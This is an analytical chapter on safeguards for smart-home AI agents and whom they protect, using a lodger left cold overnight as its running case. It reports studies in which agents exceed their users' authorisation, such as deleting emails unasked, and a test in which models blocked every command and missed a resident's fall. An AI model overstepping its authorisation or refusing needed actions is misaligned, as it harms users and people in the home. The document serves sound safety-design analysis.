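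Researchers could run all these tests in a simulator once it included people, sound and heat that moves between rooms. They would have to set limits for how much cold and noise each simulated person tolerates, but real people's limits vary. In a trial in actual homes, researchers could ask people about their limits, provided that they also interviewed the lodger, the cleaner and the neighbour without the account holder in the room.

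## Limits on what a home agent may do, and whom they protect

A test can show how often an agent leaves a lodger cold, but preventing it takes some limit on the agent. One argument for such limits has five steps:

1. Commands that are safe alone can be unsafe together.
2. A home agent chooses its commands when someone makes a request, so nobody can check all the combinations when they install it.
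3. So something must check commands between the agent and the devices.
4. Such a check protects only people whom its rules and sensors represent.
5. So some limits must be about people, not only about devices.

The case for checking an agent's commands is strong, but the claim about whom a check protects is overstated. Correcting that claim changes how limits concerning people should be designed.

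### Why a check at installation is not enough

*IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) gives an example of harmless rules that combine badly. While the owner is on holiday, one rule switches the lights on and off to make the house look occupied. An app treats the living-room light coming on as a sign that she is back and sets the home's mode to Home. Another app responds to that mode by turning on the heater and a slow cooker and unlocking the patio door.

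It is less clear how often this happens in real homes, because researchers found most such clashes in sets of apps they had put together themselves. In one IoTGuard test, they gave an app access to every switch in the house if its description was broad enough, which makes clashes more likely. A home agent also has an advantage over a collection of apps, because one program chooses all its commands and can read the state of the house before sending each one. But its commands still combine with what people do by hand and with stored rules, such as the lodger's rule for opening the window.

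A house has a limited number of devices and each accepts a limited set of commands, so an engineer may be able to check everything in advance, as the model checker in the heater-and-window example did. That proof depended on the guards on each command, which the engineer can verify at installation but a program still has to apply whenever the agent sends a command. Alternatively, the agent could choose only among routines that a tool such as Knox had already approved, but then it could not work out a new response to a cold snap.

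Some limits work better inside the device, where they still apply if the hub fails. But a thermostat has no information about whether a window is open, so a limit that involves both needs a program that receives the state of each.

The overnight heating decision shows how different limits would affect the lodger. At 11 p.m., the agent is about to turn off the heating until 7 a.m. to keep the bill low. This time the lodger is certainly at home, asleep. The account holder would gain 2 points and the lodger would lose 6.

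### Permissions by device type

The simplest limit is to give an agent access to only some devices. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* explains that devices carry different levels of risk, which help developers decide what access to request. For example, a holiday-rental app has a good reason to open locks, but a film-streaming app does not. Google treats devices as sensitive if they can provide physical access to the home or share sensitive data. An app must pass a certification that covers how it handles data before it can request access to these devices. The person who manages the home can grant or revoke access by app, household member and type of device.

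This definition seems to exclude thermostats, which let nobody into the house and reveal fairly little. Google even suggests using Gemini to change a thermostat's mode. The agent's command would go through and the lodger would get cold, because the definition covers intruders and leaked data but not discomfort or illness from a cold room.

When the account holder connects Google Home to Gemini, Google lets Gemini control the same homes and devices as her account, including any that someone adds or shares with her later. If the lodger added his own bedroom heater to the home, Gemini could control that too.

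Permissions are a strong safeguard because they do not rely on the model's judgement. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected agents to a live Home Assistant system through a restricted set of tools. The agents needed a temporary digital key, which the user could revoke at any time, and the researchers connected no critical devices. When they asked an agent for information from a restricted part of the system, it tried the tools it had but could not get the information. However, the researchers gave the agents broader access than Home Assistant's standard interface for language models allows, because that interface excluded administrative tasks.

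If the account holder did not let the agent control the heating, the lodger would stay warm that night, even if no sensor could detect him. But the agent also could not warm his room on a colder night, and the account holder would lose much of the saving she had asked for.

### Runtime enforcement

A permission allows or forbids the use of a device whatever the circumstances. Runtime enforcement means checking each command just before it runs, and blocking or changing it if it breaks a rule. In homes, the method goes back to IoTGuard, which applied it to stored rules in four steps:

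1. When someone installs an app, a program inserts extra code in front of each command.
2. When an event sets off the app, the extra code sends a server the event, the commands that would follow and their conditions.
3. The server adds these to a graph of what all the apps have done so far, with links wherever one app's action triggers another app.
4. The server compares the graph with a list of policies and replies "pass" or "reject". The command runs only if it passes.

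In the holiday example, IoTGuard blocks the command to unlock the patio door because a policy requires doors to be locked when the user is away. Celik and colleagues wrote 20 apps with deliberate flaws, and IoTGuard stopped all 12 of the resulting violations. The check added about a tenth of a second to a response that already took half a second. Twelve violations is a small sample, and the researchers wrote both the flawed apps and the policies.

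Blocking a command can also cause harm. The IoTGuard paper gives the example of a security service that has to enter the house while the owner is on holiday, but a policy keeps the door locked. When two policies contradict each other, as with the sprinklers and the water leak, the user is supposed to choose between them in advance. If she has not, IoTGuard enforces the first policy that matches or asks her.

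IoTGuard would let the agent turn off the lodger's heating, because none of its 30 device policies, adapted from Soteria's, sets a minimum temperature for a person. One policy forbids turning on the heater while "the user" is away. If the account holder spent the night elsewhere and the system recognised only her as the user, it would block any attempt to turn on the lodger's heating. She could add a policy for him, but nothing would require her to, because IoTGuard's design assumes that device owners are trustworthy.

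### AgentSpec

IoTGuard inserts its checks into the code of apps, but a home agent has no code that lists its commands. Its tool calls do pass through an ordinary program, which can check them there. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, created a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The trigger can be a planned action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The response can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a set action or make the model re-examine its plan. This rule is for a household robot:

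```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the robot pours anything, the program checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. It lets the robot water a houseplant but not pour water onto a laptop.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot completed 28.57 per cent of the tasks that created a fire hazard and 78.57 per cent of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it completed no tasks in any of the ten hazard categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows how well rules work against dangers that someone has already identified.

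They also had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, write the rules. Of the tasks these rules blocked, 95.56 per cent were really risky (the precision), and they blocked 70.96 per cent of all risky tasks (the recall). The paper also describes the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped, which does not fit with the recall. One rule was meant to prevent the robot from putting a lit candle in the wrong place, but did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, but allowed a kettle full of wine. A third banned all pouring, so the robot could not water plants.

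A rule for the lodger might look like this:

```
rule @keep_lodger_warm
trigger turn_off_heating
check lodger_at_home
      room_below_18_before_restart
enforce stop
end
```

The second condition uses the cooling formula. If his room cools as the partner's did and the outside air is at 0 °C, the room will be at 13.4 °C by seven. Both conditions are then true, so the program blocks the command and he stays warm. If the outside air is at 15 °C, the room will still be at 18.4 °C in the morning, and the heating can be turned off. Another rule could turn the heating back on whenever the room fell to 18 °C, without needing a forecast.

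This is the first limit that clearly protects the lodger, but only if somebody writes the rule and the system can tell that he is at home. If the system relies on his phone and he has left it at work, it will treat him as absent. The rule then fails much as the candle rule did, because it does not correctly check the fact it depends on.

### Asking for confirmation

An agent can also ask before it acts. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do only what their users have authorised. In the paper's opening example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, so this would count as safe in a test that covered only harmful results.

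The researchers started from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing and which actions would go too far. The tasks cover ten subject areas, none of which is home control. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent.

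Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. This difference may overstate the benefit of asking, because agents might ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The user was also a program that always replied and always refused actions outside the instruction, whereas a real account holder may approve a request without reading it.

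Keeping the agent within its authorisation would not necessarily help the lodger, because only the account holder's instruction determines what the agent may do. She asked for a low bill, and turning off the heating is a reasonable way to achieve it. If the agent asks her at eleven, she may keep the heating on for his sake, but she may also approve turning it off because she wants the saving or thinks he is out. If she is asleep, whether he stays warm depends on whether the system treats no answer as a refusal.

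The agent could instead ask the lodger, who knows whether he will be at home and how much he minds the cold. But the agent would need a way to contact him before he went to bed, and someone would have to decide that the agent should take his answer into account.

### Acting first, with notice and undo

A system can let people act without asking permission, then notify everyone affected, who can reverse the action. Malkin, Luo and colleagues studied this idea for people who share devices in *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*. In their design, anyone in the home can start controlling a device by entering a code displayed on or near it. The system notifies the existing users, who can revoke the new person's access. Similarly, people with access to recordings and other stored data can view them at any time, but the system notifies anyone whose data they view.

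The researchers surveyed 604 people in the United States, who chose between this optimistic approach and more familiar ones for devices they imagined owning. On average, about 20 per cent preferred the optimistic approach, but almost 40 per cent preferred it for reviewing data from some sensitive devices, such as cameras. In one survey of 100 people, 31 chose it for controlling lights and only 20 for a thermostat. One man who wanted sole control of the thermostat said that dads don't let other people adjust it.

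This approach could help the lodger because he could access the thermostat without the account holder's approval. Suppose his room cools as in the AgentSpec example, and he wakes at three, when the room is at 16.4 °C. He turns the heating on with his phone. If the heating at full power could eventually hold the room at 30 °C, the room takes another two and a half hours to reach 18 °C. By then, he has spent almost four and a half hours below 18 °C. The account holder could also revoke his access when she saw the notification.

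If the same principle applied to the agent, it would turn off the heating and notify the lodger, who could turn it back on. A message at eleven at night would either wake him or go unread, while one at eight would give him time to object if he had the app and looked at it.

Malkin and colleagues warn that their approach depends on trust and on people facing consequences if they abuse their access. They consider it a poor fit for abusive relationships and one-time visitors, and suggest that domestic workers may need a different one. A lodger who could lose his room may also hesitate to override the agent every night, even if the app allows it.

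### Limits that protect people without detecting them

Each of these limits could protect the lodger, but usually only after somebody had written a rule for him, asked him or given him access. This seems to support the claim that a check protects only the people its rules and sensors represent.

Some limits protect people whether or not the system has detected them. A rule that every room must stay at 18 °C or above protects the lodger, the partner, the cleaner and a visiting baby, though it mentions none of them and needs only thermometers. Google's ban on agents unlocking doors protects everyone inside from intruders. Only limits that depend on detecting who is present, such as "at least 18 °C when someone is home", can fail to protect people because the system missed them.

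The counterexample also weakens the case for writing limits about people. If a simple limit on a device can protect everyone, it might be better to write more limits of that kind. This is often right for heating, but noise is harder because the partner sleeps by day. Keeping the extractor fan off from ten at night until seven in the morning protects the neighbour and the lodger but not the partner, and keeping it off at all hours would leave the bathroom damp. A noise limit that suits everyone has to take account of when and where each person sleeps.

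Even the 18 °C rule comes from a judgement about people, because the World Health Organization chose the figure to protect their health. An engineer can therefore start with what people in and around the home can tolerate, then look for the simplest device limit that keeps conditions within those bounds, even if that limit doesn't mention people.

As with the priorities in Kratos+ and the weights on other people's welfare, the account holder would probably be able to change the limit, so she could remove one that cost her money. A minimum temperature would protect the lodger better if changing it required his consent or if his tenancy agreement guaranteed it.

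### Whether a capable model needs written rules

A written rule against letting a sleeping lodger get cold may seem unnecessary, because a language model can work out that he would mind. No list of rules can anticipate everything that happens in a home, and a model may handle an unexpected situation better than a rule written for a different one. For example, a capable model would probably recognise without a written rule that a kettle of wine does not belong on the stove. AgentSpec makes some use of this ability when it has the model re-examine its own plan.

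But models do not reliably act on what they could infer. In the authorisation study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95 per cent of tasks. Of all completed runs, 19.1 per cent included an action the user had not authorised. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched versions of tasks. Agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). They took the unauthorised action in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. These tasks tested respect for the user's instructions rather than consideration for other people, so the results are only indirect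 evidence about how an agent would treat a lodger.

A more capable model also does not help the cleaner if nothing in its data suggests that she is there. The model could choose the temperature of the lodger's room while a separate program enforced the 18 °C minimum. If the model took the lodger's comfort into account, the program would rarely have to override it.

### Whether strict limits make an agent useless

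An agent that never acts causes few side effects, but nobody would want it. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can reward this behaviour. It examines whether a system can tell a real command from other speech and text in a home, such as a line on television, a conversation between residents or words on a screen.

The researchers acted out and filmed 17 scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In each scene, the system had to run one possible command, block it or ask the user. Only three scenes called for action, two with genuine commands and one with a person who had fallen. A program that always blocks the command is therefore right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82.4 per cent).

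None of the nine model set-ups scored higher than 82.4 per cent, and the best one matched that score by blocking everything. Eight carried out none of the three necessary actions, and the other carried out one. None raised the alarm for the fall. The researchers also worked out that simple detectors for wake words, body positions and text on screens would have acted in all 17 scenes, catching the fall but also acting on speech from the television.

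The pilot was so small that one scene changes the score by almost 6 points. It used open models that could run on a single graphics processor, so stronger models may do better. But the missed fall shows that refusing to act can endanger the people in a home. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining a sensitive fall detector with a model that filters out its false alarms.

Strict limits don't have to make an agent this passive. AgentSpec's hand-written rules lowered the robot's success on safe tasks by only about four percentage points, probably because they blocked only particular actions.

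### How much sensing protection requires

A limit that depends on who is at home may require more monitoring of the people it protects. The account holder might put a motion detector or a camera in the lodger's room to find out whether he is in bed. A sleeping person moves little, so the camera would probably work better, but it would also intrude more. One of the vision models in the PromptShield study needed about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which the researchers consider too much for continuous use in a home. A household using a similar model would probably have to send the video to an outside company.

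The overnight figures show how much this monitoring could be worth. Suppose that the lodger is at home with probability p and that his room stays at 18 °C or above every night. He is always protected, but the account holder gives up her 2 points even when he is away. A perfect detector would let her turn off the heating on those nights, so it would gain her an average of

2 × (1 − p)

points a night. If he is at home nine nights out of ten, that is 0.2 points. A bedroom camera would be a large intrusion for such a small saving, and he could provide most of the same information by telling the agent when he was going away.

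Detecting whether someone is present is more useful in rooms that people seldom use. If someone is in the kitchen on only one day in ten, and turning off its heating also saves 2 points a day, then knowing when the kitchen will be empty is worth an average of 1.8 points a day. But the cleaner comes on Thursdays, so the agent could use a calendar entry to decide when to heat the kitchen, without a camera watching her work.
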